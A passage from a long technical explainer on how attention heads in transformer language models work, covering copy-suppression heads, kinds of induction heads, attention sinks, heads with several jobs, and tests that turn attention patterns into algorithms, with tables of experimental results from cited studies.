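Recalculating the attention is a much stricter test, because it removes everything else from the query. The simple version preserved only 25% of the effect. The refined version preserved 61%, but it also counted related tokens, such as " prison" for " prisons", and learned a multiplier and an offset for each token in the vocabulary. A learned offset can make the head favour a token regardless of what the model is predicting, so some of the improvement may come from token identity.

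The refined version failed badly in 57 of 6,000 cases. In 39 of them, the real head attended most to a capitalised word. McDougall and colleagues think the head was still doing copy suppression in these cases and their method failed to detect it.

The name sentences also suggest that the query depends on more than the predicted token's unembedding vector. When McDougall and colleagues split the name movers' output into a part along the "Mary" unembedding vector and a part perpendicular to it, the perpendicular part had slightly more influence on L10H7's attention. They don't know what the perpendicular part represents. In web text, the two parts tended to matter in the same cases, so it may be another aspect of the same prediction.

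A token's effective embedding does not fully account for its key either. L10H7 gave the most important source tokens an average weight of 0.21. Reducing each key's input to the part along its token's effective embedding typically lowered that weight by 0.09, so the head must also use information that earlier layers added at the source.

### Does suppression develop to correct copying?

McDougall and colleagues suggest several reasons why copy-suppression heads might form. Early heads may learn to repeat recent words too readily, and later heads may learn to correct them. Copy-suppression heads may also prevent overconfidence. Removing L10H7's direct effect changed GPT-2 Small from overconfident to underconfident overall. Both explanations could be true, since excessive copying would be one source of overconfidence.

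If the first explanation is right, copying should appear before suppression during training. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) found this order in three Pythia models. For a time early in training, the models give a higher probability to the repeated name, "John", than to the correct name, "Mary". In the model with 160 million parameters, accuracy fell to 32%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

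At that point, some heads were already copying "John", but the head that later did most to suppress "John" gave less than 1% of its attention to the second mention of the name. That share rose to 85% a thousand training steps later and to 93% by the end of training. When Dahiya and Blondin put the head's final weights into the early model, accuracy rose to 69%.

This is good evidence that copying came first and that the later head helped to correct it. But it doesn't show that the head was following the prediction. It might attend to "John" because the name is repeated, as the S-inhibition heads do. Running the test with unembedding queries on this head at different stages of training would help to show which explanation is right.

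### Weaker suppression in larger models

McDougall and colleagues also found copy-suppression heads in larger models, Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but these heads affected the logits much less than those in GPT-2 Small. They suggest that models with more heads spread copy suppression across more of them.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) measured the trend in six Pythia models. It used versions of the same QK and OV tests to choose two copy-suppression heads in each model, then measured how much they reduced the logit difference in the name sentences. The reduction was about 1.1 logits, or 25% of the final logit difference, in the smallest model (410 million parameters) and only 0.2 logits, or 5%, in the largest (12 billion).

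This also affects self-repair. Gupta and colleagues removed enough of the heads that retrieve the correct name to reduce its direct support by 0.5 logits. In the smallest model, weaker suppression made up for about 73% of the loss, and other changes made up for the rest. In the largest model, weaker suppression made up for only a little over 10%, and about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits were not recovered.

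Larger models may have less copying to correct. Under the logit lens, the preference for the correct name in the four smaller models rose above its final value in the middle layers and then fell. In the two largest, it was highest at the final layer.

But Gupta and colleagues counted two heads in every model. If larger models spread suppression over more heads, counting only two would miss a greater share of it in the 12-billion-parameter model than in the smallest one. Adding up the effect of every head that passes the weight tests would show how much of the decline is real.

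## Do all heads with an induction pattern run the same algorithm?

Heads with an induction pattern do not all run the same algorithm. The induction score tests one prediction of the induction hypothesis, and only on repeated random tokens. Heads that pass can still differ in how much of the preceding text they match and in what they copy. Other heads copy whole words and may fail the test, because random tokens rarely form words.

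### When a token has two earlier continuations

In the sequence [A][X][B] … [C][X][D] … [A][X], the current token X has two earlier copies, one followed by B and one by D. A head that matches only X should attend to B and D about equally, apart from any recency effect. A head that also matches the token before X should attend more to B, because that copy of X also follows A.

Suppose there are 20 sources and a match on X scores 6, as in the " purple lamp" example. If a match on the token before X adds another 2, the weights are:

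| What the head matches | Score of B | Score of D | Weight on B | Weight on D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X only | 6 | 6 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| X and the token before it | 8 | 6 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The induction score would hardly distinguish these two heads. In a repeated random block, a token usually has only one earlier copy, and the tokens before that copy also match. Even a head that needed five matching tokens in a row would score highly, since only the first four positions of the second block would lack a long enough match. Plotting the score by position in the second block would be an easy check, because such a head's score should start near zero and then rise.

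*Induction head circuits for longer sequences*, from the same blog as the posts on the previous-token head and recency, tried the B-or-D case on the same two-layer model. The model gave B a probability of 0.065 and D only 0.013, although D was more recent. The post then made the choice harder by putting more shared tokens where X is:

| Shared tokens | Probability of B | Probability of D |
|---|---|---|
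| 0 | 0.064 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.065 | 0.013 |
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.029 |
| 3 | 0.052 | 0.044 |
| 4 | 0.047 | 0.049 |

With no shared tokens, this is ordinary induction. With four, the model can no longer use A to choose.

For the induction head to match two tokens, the key at B must also include A from two positions back, and the query at the last X must also include A from one position back. In this model, another first-layer head spreads its attention over the previous four or five tokens, with a peak two positions back. Patching showed that both this "look-back-two" head and the previous-token head mattered when there was one shared token, and that the look-back-two head mattered most when there were two or three.

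A head that averages several tokens may lose their order. To test this, the post used a text containing [A][Y][X][B] and [C][X][Y][D], each twice, and ended it with [Y][A][X]. X had been followed by B twice and by Y twice. The final A and Y were in the opposite order from the text before B, but the model still gave B a logit 5.61 higher than Y's. The post doesn't treat this result as conclusive, but the result suggests that the head matches a loose collection of recent tokens more than an exact sequence.

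### A rule for partial matches

D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, describe a more orderly version of this algorithm. They trained transformers on sequences in which the next token depends on the last k tokens, according to a rule that changes from sequence to sequence. They proved that a two-layer circuit can weight each source by how well its preceding tokens match the current ones:

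weight on source ∝ exp(β₁m₁ + β₂m₂ + … + βₖmₖ)

Here m₁ is 1 if the current token matches the token just before the source, m₂ is 1 if the tokens one step further back match, and so on. Each m is otherwise 0. Each β sets how much the corresponding match counts. The textbook induction head uses only β₁, while the longer matcher in the first table has β₁ = 6 and β₂ = 2.

Graded weights are useful because long exact matches are good evidence but often don't exist. When there isn't one, the head can fall back on shorter matches, much as older language models based on word counts did. The transformers that D'Angelo and colleagues trained developed the predicted attention patterns.

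The formula requires tokens to match in order. In the blog's last test, only X matches in the right place for either continuation, so the formula would weight B and Y equally. The blog's model therefore seems to run a somewhat different algorithm, even though its induction head would produce the usual diagonal line.

### Longer matches in larger models

*Not all induction heads are created equal* (Saanum and Schulz, 2025) compared induction heads within one layer of the open model Qwen2.5-1.5B. The input repeated a phrase from *Richard III* seven times, so each token had several earlier copies. Head 15.1 attended mostly to the latest repetition, 15.6 to the first, and 15.4 about equally to all of them. Head 15.7 also attended to the tokens around the expected one.

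They then scrambled the tokens in the third repetition. Heads 15.4 and 15.7 almost stopped attending to that repetition, although it contained the same tokens as before. A head that matched only the current token would have kept attending to whatever followed each copy of that token.

Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, extended this to more models. They selected heads with the standard score on repeated random tokens, then tested them on sequences made from several fixed orderings of the same tokens. If one ordering is b, c, a and another is c, b, a, the token after c depends on which ordering is in use. Some of the selected heads learned to attend to the right continuation, while others, in earlier layers, kept attending to all the possible continuations.

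When Saanum and colleagues zeroed previous-token head 13.4 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, induction head 14.3 still attended mainly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost completely lost the ability to select the right one. They suggest that a chain of previous-token heads passes information forward from several tokens back.

A simpler explanation is also possible. Matching two tokens requires the previous token in the query, so head 13.4 could supply that token while other heads supply the basic match. Separately patching head 13.4's contributions to the queries and keys of head 14.3 would help show which explanation is right.

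GPT-2 Small also has both kinds of head. Kissane and colleagues found that head 5.1 does induction mainly when a long stretch of text matches, while 5.5 generally does it after a short match. This may be why repeating whole passages changed 5.1's behaviour so much in the mean-field experiments, while 5.5 already stood out on ordinary text.

Heads that use longer matches seem to be common. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on passages from novels. For each source, he counted how many tokens in a row matched and compared the head's attention with its average at the same distance. A value of 1 means no preference:

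| Head | One matching token | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads, weighted average | 1.7 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| 17.26 | 5.1 | 19.8 | 19.0 |
| 18.0 | 20.7 | 176.3 | 147.0 |
| 20.6 | 7.0 | 52.3 | 66.7 |

Of the 107 heads that responded strongly to a single match, 101 responded at least 1.5 times as strongly to longer ones, five responded about equally to both, and one responded less to longer ones.

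Oskin sees the same exponential weighting here that D'Angelo and colleagues found. The jump from one matching token to two fits that explanation, but if every extra match counted equally, there should be a similar jump from two to three, and there is hardly any. Many of these heads may effectively match two tokens. Alternatively, their weights may already be close to the maximum of 1 after two matches.

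### Choosing a match without matching more tokens

A head can attend more to one earlier match than another for reasons other than the length of the match. Saanum and colleagues used a prompt that mentions San Antonio with the Alamo and San Francisco with the Golden Gate Bridge, then ends with "After seeing the Alamo I realized how much I liked San". Head 19.3 attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while head 2.3 attended about equally to both. The same contrast appeared across 32 prompts of this kind.

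The last "San" follows "liked", but neither of the earlier "San"s does, so head 19.3 must use other information, perhaps about the Alamo. It could also be following the model's prediction, which may already favour "Antonio" by layer 19.

Oskin found similar choices in Mistral-7B. He compared a group of heads that copy from earlier text with a rule that always chooses the longest match. In about a tenth of the cases where the heads' choice yielded a prediction, that prediction was right and the rule's was wrong. In roughly 80% of those cases, the tokens before the chosen copy of the current token didn't match at all. For example, the heads completed "said the" with "sergeant", copied from "said my convict to the sergeant" hundreds of tokens earlier.

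Oskin concludes that the heads choose by content. But "right" here means agreeing with the model's own prediction, so the result doesn't rule out heads that follow the prediction either. The induction score is measured on random text, which has no scenes or topics to choose by, so it can't be used to detect any of these choices.

### Copying a token or copying a word

Some heads with an induction pattern pass on a position or suppress a token. Even those that promote what they read may differ in what they copy.

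Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, distinguish token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. They used patching to look for both in four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters.

To find concept heads, they used words that the model splits into several tokens, such as "waxwing", which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". The test has four steps:

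1. The prompt contains random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again, followed by "w".
2. An altered prompt has different tokens in the first half, so there is no "waxwing" to copy.
3. The researchers take one head's output at the position just before the final "w" in the original prompt and patch it into the altered one.
4. They measure how much more likely "ax" becomes after "w".

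A head that copies one token at a time should help only with "w" at the patched position. If "ax" also becomes more likely, the head has probably carried information about the whole word. To find token heads, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured the effect on the very next token instead:

concept copying score = average increase in P(second token of the word)

token copying score = average increase in P(next random token)

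A head could also raise the second token by copying a list of arbitrary tokens. When Feucht and colleagues checked this with random tokens, the largest effects were at most a third as large as with real words. Heads with high concept scores did not tend to have high token scores in any of the models.

Token heads and concept heads attend to different parts of a word. When Llama-2-7B is about to copy "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", token heads attend to "window" and concept heads attend to "ane". The last token is a sensible place to find the word's meaning, because the model can't combine all the pieces before it reaches that token.

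Random tokens rarely form words, so concept heads usually have no word ending to attend to. Some of Llama-2-7B's concept heads had induction scores of up to 0.20 on a version of the score that also accounts for the size of the value vectors, which would be below the usual cut-off of 0.3. A few heads, such as 11.2, attend both to the next token and to the end of the word, so the two behaviors aren't always in separate heads.

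### Removing each kind of head

Feucht and colleagues gave the models a list of ten words and asked for a matching list, such as translations or exact copies. They then mean-ablated the highest-scoring heads of each kind. In Llama-2-7B, the results were:

| Task | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |
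| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | Little change | Accuracy falls |

Each ablation damages a task that the other leaves intact, which is strong evidence for two routes. Either route can copy English words, so an experiment that tested only ordinary copying would have found no difference.

Removing 32 token heads also made Llama-2-7B paraphrase a sentence it was supposed to copy, changing "many cases" to "many times". Llama-3-8B rewrote a loop in Python as a shorter expression with the same result.

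The separation was less clear in other models. In Pythia-6.9B, removing token heads also damaged translation, and in OLMo-2-7B, removing concept heads also damaged nonsense copying. The separation was also weaker for single-token words, perhaps because copying the token is then nearly the same as copying the word.

### Moving a meaning into another language

If concept heads copy meanings, their output should work in any language. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of 80 concept heads while Llama-2-7B was translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian. They patched these outputs into a prompt that asked the model to translate a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child".

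So these heads carried the meaning but not the target language. For some language pairs, patching another group, called function vector heads, changed the output language but kept the meaning.

In a follow-up, *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) used the heads' weights to transform the model's internal vectors before doing arithmetic such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing. With the concept heads' weights, the vector nearest the result was the right answer 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the untransformed vectors. The token heads' weights instead brought out spelling and word form, as in coding − code + dance = dancing.

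### What a count of induction heads measures

Adding a copying test to the induction score helps show whether heads run the same algorithm, but only for token induction. Olsson and colleagues found that heads that attend to the right token also tend to promote it, and that this correlation is strongest among the heads with the highest induction scores. Heads that barely pass an attention cut-off are therefore less certain to copy.

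*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) requires a head to pass both tests, and only seven of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did. The study also found ten "opinion heads", which respond to a cue that names a particular answer. None of them passed both tests, so ordinary token induction is an unlikely explanation for what they do. The result doesn't rule out concept induction, because both tests used random tokens.

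The number of heads with high induction scores isn't a good measure of how well a model copies. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) added a dedicated copying component to models with 1.7 billion parameters. On random sequences of 128 tokens, these models had 4 heads with induction scores above 0.3, compared with 13–15 in ordinary models, but copied better.

### Two induction heads with different histories

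Two heads that both do token induction may still be useful on different kinds of text. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) studied this in a two-layer model with 16 heads and no feed-forward layers. They mean-ablated each head, collected the 1,000 predictions that worsened most, and sorted these into repeated sequences, matching brackets, and common phrases with or without gaps.

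By the end of training, heads 1.6 and 1.7 both mainly helped the model predict repeated sequences. But removing 1.6 hurt predictions more than removing 1.7 when the repeats contained punctuation and special characters, which are common in code. The researchers estimated that specifying each head's weights takes almost the same amount of information on general text, but significantly more for 1.6 on code. Head 1.7 also formed several thousand training steps earlier.

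Other heads also changed function during training. Heads 0.1 and 0.4, which later became previous-token heads, were still helping to predict common phrases after 8,500 steps. Head 0.7 first helped to complete words such as "Fitzgerald" and later helped to match brackets. An induction score from the finished model doesn't show these changes, and averaging it over random tokens hides any difference between code symbols and ordinary words.

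These differences don't prove that 1.6 and 1.7 run different algorithms, since both could apply the same matching rule to different tokens. The sorting method would also miss some differences, because it counted a prediction as induction only if the head attended most to the token right after the earlier copy. It would not count cases where a head helped with a repeated word by attending to the word's end.

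## What can an attention pattern hide?

Two models can solve the same task equally well with very different attention patterns. A head can also put most of its attention on a token while taking almost no information from it, or do several unrelated jobs when an analyst has seen only one. In each case the pattern correctly shows where the head attends, but the obvious interpretation of it is wrong.

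### Brackets that cancel out

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied models that learn to write nested brackets. A sequence is valid if its brackets close in the right order, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. They also limited the depth of nesting. In their main experiments, which used two types of bracket, at most four brackets could be open at once.

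A programmer would solve this with a stack, a list that gives access only to its last item. The program adds each opening bracket to the end of the list and removes it when its closing bracket arrives, so the last bracket on the list is the only one that can close next. A head could do the same job by attending to the last bracket that is still open, and earlier researchers had found heads with patterns like this.

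But a head can also attend to every bracket, as long as matched pairs cancel out. After "[()", the round brackets no longer matter, and only the square one can close next. Suppose the value vectors of "[" and "(" are w and v, and the value of the token that marks the start is zero. These three heads all work:

| Pattern | Weight on start | On "[" | On "(" | On ")" | Value of ")" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
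| Like a stack | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −v | 0.97w |
| Uniform | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −v | 0.25w |
| Mostly on the matched pair | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | −2v | 0.05w |

The models in the proof rescale this output to a standard length, so the next step receives the same vector in all three cases. The last head puts 90% of its attention on two brackets that together contribute nothing.

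A source's value vector doesn't depend on the destination. For the cancellation to work everywhere, the ratio between the weights of an opening bracket and its partner must therefore stay the same for every closing bracket that reads them. In terms of scores:

score(i, opening) − score(i, partner) = the same number for every such destination i

Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition. They proved that a two-layer model must satisfy it to make the best possible predictions at every length, and that some models that satisfy it make those predictions. The proof assumes that the first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth.

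The condition is necessary because if each "()" inserted into a sequence left a small remainder, the remainders would add up. With enough pairs, the contribution of the bracket that is still open would become negligible after rescaling.

The condition restricts only the difference between partners, so the rest of the pattern can vary freely. Even a model whose heads all attend uniformly can satisfy it. Its first layer can find the nesting depth by counting. If each opening bracket contributes 1 and each closing bracket −1, the average over n brackets and the start token is depth / (n + 1). The start token provides a second average, 1 / (n + 1), and dividing the first by the second gives the depth. Models that Wen and colleagues trained with uniform attention were more than 99% accurate.

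### Equally accurate models with different patterns

A proof that such solutions exist doesn't show that ordinary training finds them, so Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models, with one head per layer, from 40 random starting points. The training sequences had fewer than 28 brackets. All the models predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly on similar sequences, but most of their second-layer patterns did not look like a stack.

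To compare two patterns, A and B, they added up the squared differences between corresponding weights:

variation = Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − Bᵢⱼ)²

On one sequence of 16 brackets, the average variation was 2.20 for models with position vectors, 2.27 for models without them, and 2.85 for randomly generated patterns.

This doesn't mean that the trained patterns were almost random. Random patterns spread their attention over many sources, so they don't differ much from each other. If two patterns each put all their attention on one source per row, and never chose the same source in the same row, their variation would be about 30. In three-layer models, the third-layer patterns had an average variation of 24 to 26 on slightly longer sequences, compared with 3.33 for random patterns. Those heads must often have attended sharply to different places.

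When Wen and colleagues fixed the first layer so that it passed on only type and depth, the variation in one set of two-layer models fell to 0.24. They suggest that this constraint leaves fewer solutions that training can reach.

Equal accuracy also doesn't guarantee that the models ran the same algorithm. They did worse on sequences of 400 to 500 brackets, so they hadn't learned the exact rule, and they may have learned different approximations to it. The experiments show that similar accuracy is compatible with many attention patterns, but the evidence that this holds for a fully correct model comes from the theorem.

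Wen and colleagues penalised models for changing their predictions when matched brackets were added to the start of the input, and accuracy on long sequences improved. The penalty encourages matched brackets to cancel each other's effects, which depends on the values as well as the attention weights, and it doesn't favour any particular attention pattern.

### How far the result extends

Readable patterns can mislead too. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer model to output the bracket it had just read. This task requires no information from other positions, because the current bracket is already in the residual stream. Yet one layer attended to closing brackets, and another never attended to one of the bracket types. An analyst might take these patterns for parts of a bracket-matching algorithm.

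The theorem also applies to larger models in one sense. Extra layers can pass their input on unchanged, so a larger model can contain all the solutions of a smaller one and more. But this doesn't tell us how often training on ordinary language reaches these strange solutions. Training does repeatedly produce some familiar heads, such as previous-token heads, which appear in many separately trained models.

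The proof also covers only models that rescale the attention output before adding it to the residual stream, which GPT-style models don't do. Without rescaling, the useful part of the output shrinks towards zero as the sequence grows, and the balance condition no longer guarantees that a perfect model exists. Experiments with the standard design still produced varied attention patterns.

Wen and colleagues also proved that two models can share any one weight matrix and still do different things, so a single matrix can't identify what the whole model does. They stress that neither result rules out circuit-level studies, which combine evidence from several components.

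It's also unclear whether heads with readable patterns matter more than others in language models. Wen and colleagues compare two studies from 2019 that had different results. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled BERT's heads one at a time and found that, on most tasks, the most important head in a layer didn't tend to have a readable pattern. Voita and colleagues pruned heads, and most of the ones that remained had readable patterns. The results may differ because the remaining heads could adapt during pruning, but not when a single head was disabled.

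### Large weights that move little information

In language models, the first token often receives a large attention weight without contributing much to the head's output. Each row of the attention pattern sums to one, so a head must attend somewhere even when no token has useful information. An attention sink is a token that attracts this attention from many positions.

Sinks are common. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that 46% of the heads in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model put more than 80% of their attention on the first token, on average. The share was 73% in the 70-billion-parameter model and 78% in the 405-billion-parameter model.

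The amount a head reads from a source depends on the length of the source's value vector as well as its weight. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) derives a simple upper limit, where |vⱼ| is the length of the value vector at source j:

length of the head's output ≤ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ |vⱼ|

Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on the first token, whose value vector has length 0.1, and 0.1 on " love", whose value vector has length 1. The first token gets nine times as much attention as " love" but contributes a shorter vector, with length 0.09 compared to 0.10.

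These lengths are realistic. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) compared the lengths of value vectors within each head in five open models, and the median length at the sink was 0.05 to 0.30 of the typical length. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's keys are short too. They still produce high scores because they point in a similar direction to the queries.

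The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B, for example, attends to the special start token unless the previous token is an apostrophe. Barbero and colleagues found that, in their example, the apostrophe had the longest value vector and the start token had the shortest. So when the head puts a large weight on the start token, the previous token isn't an apostrophe and the head changes the residual stream very little.

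"Why do LLMs attend to the first token?" argues that attention sinks help a model avoid mixing information from different tokens too much. In Gemma 7B, changing "greatest" to "best" in a prompt changed the other tokens' vectors much more when the special token at the start was missing.

But removing that token may damage the model in other ways. When Barbero and colleagues removed it from a small model that had always seen it during training, the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. Better evidence comes from training models on texts of different lengths, with the same total number of tokens. Sinks barely formed when the texts were 128 tokens long and became much more common with longer texts, as the mixing explanation predicts.

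### Why the first token?

In many models, a large weight on the first token depends mainly on an indirect effect of the causal mask, though it could seem to depend on the token's position or identity. The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention layers can't mix information from other tokens into its vector.

Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, tested this in five models with rotary embeddings. They made the sixteenth token attend only to itself in every layer, then counted the heads that gave it more than 30% of their attention on average:

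| Model | Heads before the change | Heads after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.7% | 84.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.0% | 50.9% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.7% | 15.1% |

Giving the first token's key the rotation of a later position did not substantially weaken the sink in any of the models. But token identity matters in some cases. When Kiya and colleagues moved the special start token to position 16 in three of the models, it became a sink there. Whatever token replaced it at the start was also a strong sink in the two Llama models, but a much weaker one in Mistral-7B.

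These heads respond to something in the source's vector that both the causal mask and the special token can produce. This behaviour is symbolic in the terms of the permutation tests, even though it creates a vertical stripe in the pattern that looks purely positional.

### A sink doesn't always mean an idle head

Since many sinks have short value vectors, one shortcut is to treat every head with a strong sink as inactive. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on 14 models in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*. For each input, they set the outputs of selected heads to zero and checked whether accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed within 1% of normal.

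When they selected heads by attention to the first token, they could remove an average of 4.6% of heads. With the best of 11 other measures for each model, they could remove 12.2%. Choosing the best measure after seeing the results somewhat favours the alternatives, but the difference was sometimes very large. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 Instruct model, they could remove 1.5% of heads using attention to the first token and 19.5% using the best alternative. For most models, the best measure was the length of the head's output vector relative to those of other heads in the same layer.

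*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing heads with strong sinks usually does little damage. The two findings are compatible. Many sink heads may be dispensable, but some do affect the output, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also found dispensable heads that the first-token measure missed.

A sink can even supply useful information. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) found two kinds of sink in transformers that process images, and both produce the same stripe in the attention pattern. Some sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, and setting these to zero changed very little. Others had value vectors of ordinary length, so the head added nearly the same substantial vector at every position that attended to them, and removing that contribution had a clear effect.

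*Attention Sinks* (2025) describes another informative case, in which two tokens that appear later in the text act as sinks. The head's output marks each token by the sink it attended to, and the resulting groups of tokens are still visible in deeper layers.

Some newer designs let a head write less without using a sink. One adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax, so the weights can sum to less than one:

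weight on j = e^score(j) / (1 + Σₖ e^score(k))

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that this reduced attention to the first token from 65% to 3.3%.

Another design multiplies the head's output by a gate, a set of learned values between 0 and 1 that depend on the input. Qiu and colleagues used gates to reduce attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% in a model with 15 billion parameters, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026). Gates did not have this effect in Rizwan and colleagues' own models, which had only about a million parameters.

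The successful cases support the idea that sinks give heads somewhere to attend when they have nothing to read. But attention patterns can be similarly misleading in gated models, because a head can attend sharply to a relevant word and still write almost nothing if its gate is nearly closed.

### One head with three jobs

Even a head that writes a lot can be hard to label, because it may do different things on different texts. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, examined an early head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers already knew from its role in measuring the width of a line. It helps to count the characters since the last line break. On a broader range of text, they found two more behaviours:

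| Behaviour | Destination | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring a line | A line break | The previous line break |
| Joining a year | "776" in "1776" | "1" |
| Joining a split word | "ability" in "interpretability" | "interpret" |

The head's queries, keys and outputs for these behaviours formed separate clusters, so they probably aren't three examples of one general rule.

A label based on a few examples would depend on where the examples came from. Someone who studied only text with fixed-width lines would conclude that the head measures line length, however many examples they collected. Someone who saw only years and split words might call it a previous-token head, since the paired tokens are adjacent in both cases. Ablating the head on fixed-width text would confirm that it matters there, but would not reveal the other two behaviours.

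Random sampling helps, but rare behaviours are still easy to miss. If a behaviour accounts for 5% of a head's strong attention, a random sample of 20 cases has a 36% chance of containing no examples of it.

The year behaviour also has a hidden limit. When Luger and colleagues put each year from 1000 to 1999 into the same sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, even though the model splits all these years into "1" and three more digits. The 13 exceptions make up 1.3% of the range, so a test of 50 random years would have about an even chance of missing all of them.

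A narrow sample can also make a head seem more specialised than it is. Another head in the same model was known for choosing answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of its strongest examples in general text were multiple-choice questions. Its queries and keys formed one continuous cloud instead of separate clusters. Luger and colleagues think the head has one broad job, finding the content that the model is about to mention. They aren't fully convinced, because they have examined only a few examples and their description isn't yet precise enough to test.

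### When the visible word isn't the reason

Luger and colleagues found a third head that attends to places that don't belong with the current one. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said they were all in the same country, although one was not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more strongly from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities.

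In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the same head put 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") on the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written information about Zambia at the position of "a". The later head was responding to that information, not to the word itself or its grammatical role.

When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08, as expected if the head responds to a mismatch. The median weight for the other African countries was 0.27. A mismatch therefore increases the attention, but it doesn't fully explain the original weight.

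### The 2019 debate about explanation

Researchers argued in 2019 about whether attention weights could explain a model's predictions. The debate was mostly about recurrent networks with an attention layer on top. Recurrent networks are an older design that processes text one word at a time.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace tested whether the words with the largest attention weights mattered most to the prediction. They measured importance by removing words and calculating how sensitive the output was to each one. These measures often did not match the attention weights. When Jain and Wallace searched for very different weights that would leave a prediction almost unchanged, they often found them.

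Wiegreffe and Pinter replied with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately for each text while leaving the rest of the model alone, although a real model has to produce those weights itself. They instead trained complete models to make similar predictions with different attention. They then tested the original and new attention weights in a simpler model, which performed better with the original ones.

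Wiegreffe and Pinter also retrained models from different random starting points to see how much attention normally varies. On some tasks, uniform attention worked about as well as learned attention, so those tasks were poor tests of whether attention explains anything. Wen and colleagues conclude from the debate that researchers need to define "explanation" before deciding whether attention provides one.

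Jain and Wallace were testing a claim about importance, or how much each input word affects a particular prediction, whereas a claim about a head's algorithm concerns the rule that one component follows. For example, the name movers in GPT-2 Small attend mainly to "Mary", but changing the second "John" to "Mary" changes the correct answer to "John". Their attention weights are a poor guide to the importance of the second "John", even though "attends to the name that isn't repeated and copies it" describes their behaviour well.

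In the bracket model with uniform attention, every bracket gets the same weight, but only the last open one determines which bracket can close next. The weights therefore show exactly where the heads read, but not how important each bracket is. The rest of the algorithm is in the values and the later layers.

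## Which tests take an analyst from a pattern to an algorithm?

To get from a pattern to an algorithm, an analyst needs a hypothesis that could fail. The simplest test is to force the head to use the pattern the hypothesis predicts and see how well the model still works. Other tests change what goes into the head's queries and keys, and often show that a good hypothesis was only partly right.

### Replacing the pattern

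Pattern replacement swaps the head's own attention weights for the ones a hypothesis predicts and leaves the OV circuit alone. For a previous-token head, the new pattern has a weight of 1 on the previous position and 0 everywhere else. The result is a share of the damage from ablating the head:

loss recovered = (loss with head ablated − loss with new pattern) / (loss with head ablated − normal loss)

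Suppose a model's normal loss is 3.00 and ablating a head raises it to 3.20. If the loss is 3.05 with the new pattern, the pattern recovers 75% of the difference.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran this test on two-layer attention-only models, in a replication that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper:

| Head | New pattern | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
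| Previous-token | Previous token only | 99% |
| Induction | First token, and exact matches of one token | About 65% |
| Induction | The same, plus matches of two tokens | About 75% |

The 99% score is strong evidence that the first head is useful because it attends to the previous token. It doesn't show how the head finds that token, because the new pattern has the same effect whatever the original method was. For example, heads 2.2 and 4.11 in GPT-2 Small use different methods, and this test wouldn't distinguish them. The score is also an average over many tokens, so a head could break the rule in rare cases without lowering the score much.

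For the induction head, about a quarter of the loss is still unexplained. Fuzzier matches and a preference for recent matches could each account for some of it. We also can't tell from the test whether a head attends to the right token because of a match or because the model is already predicting that token.

### Scrubbing what shouldn't matter

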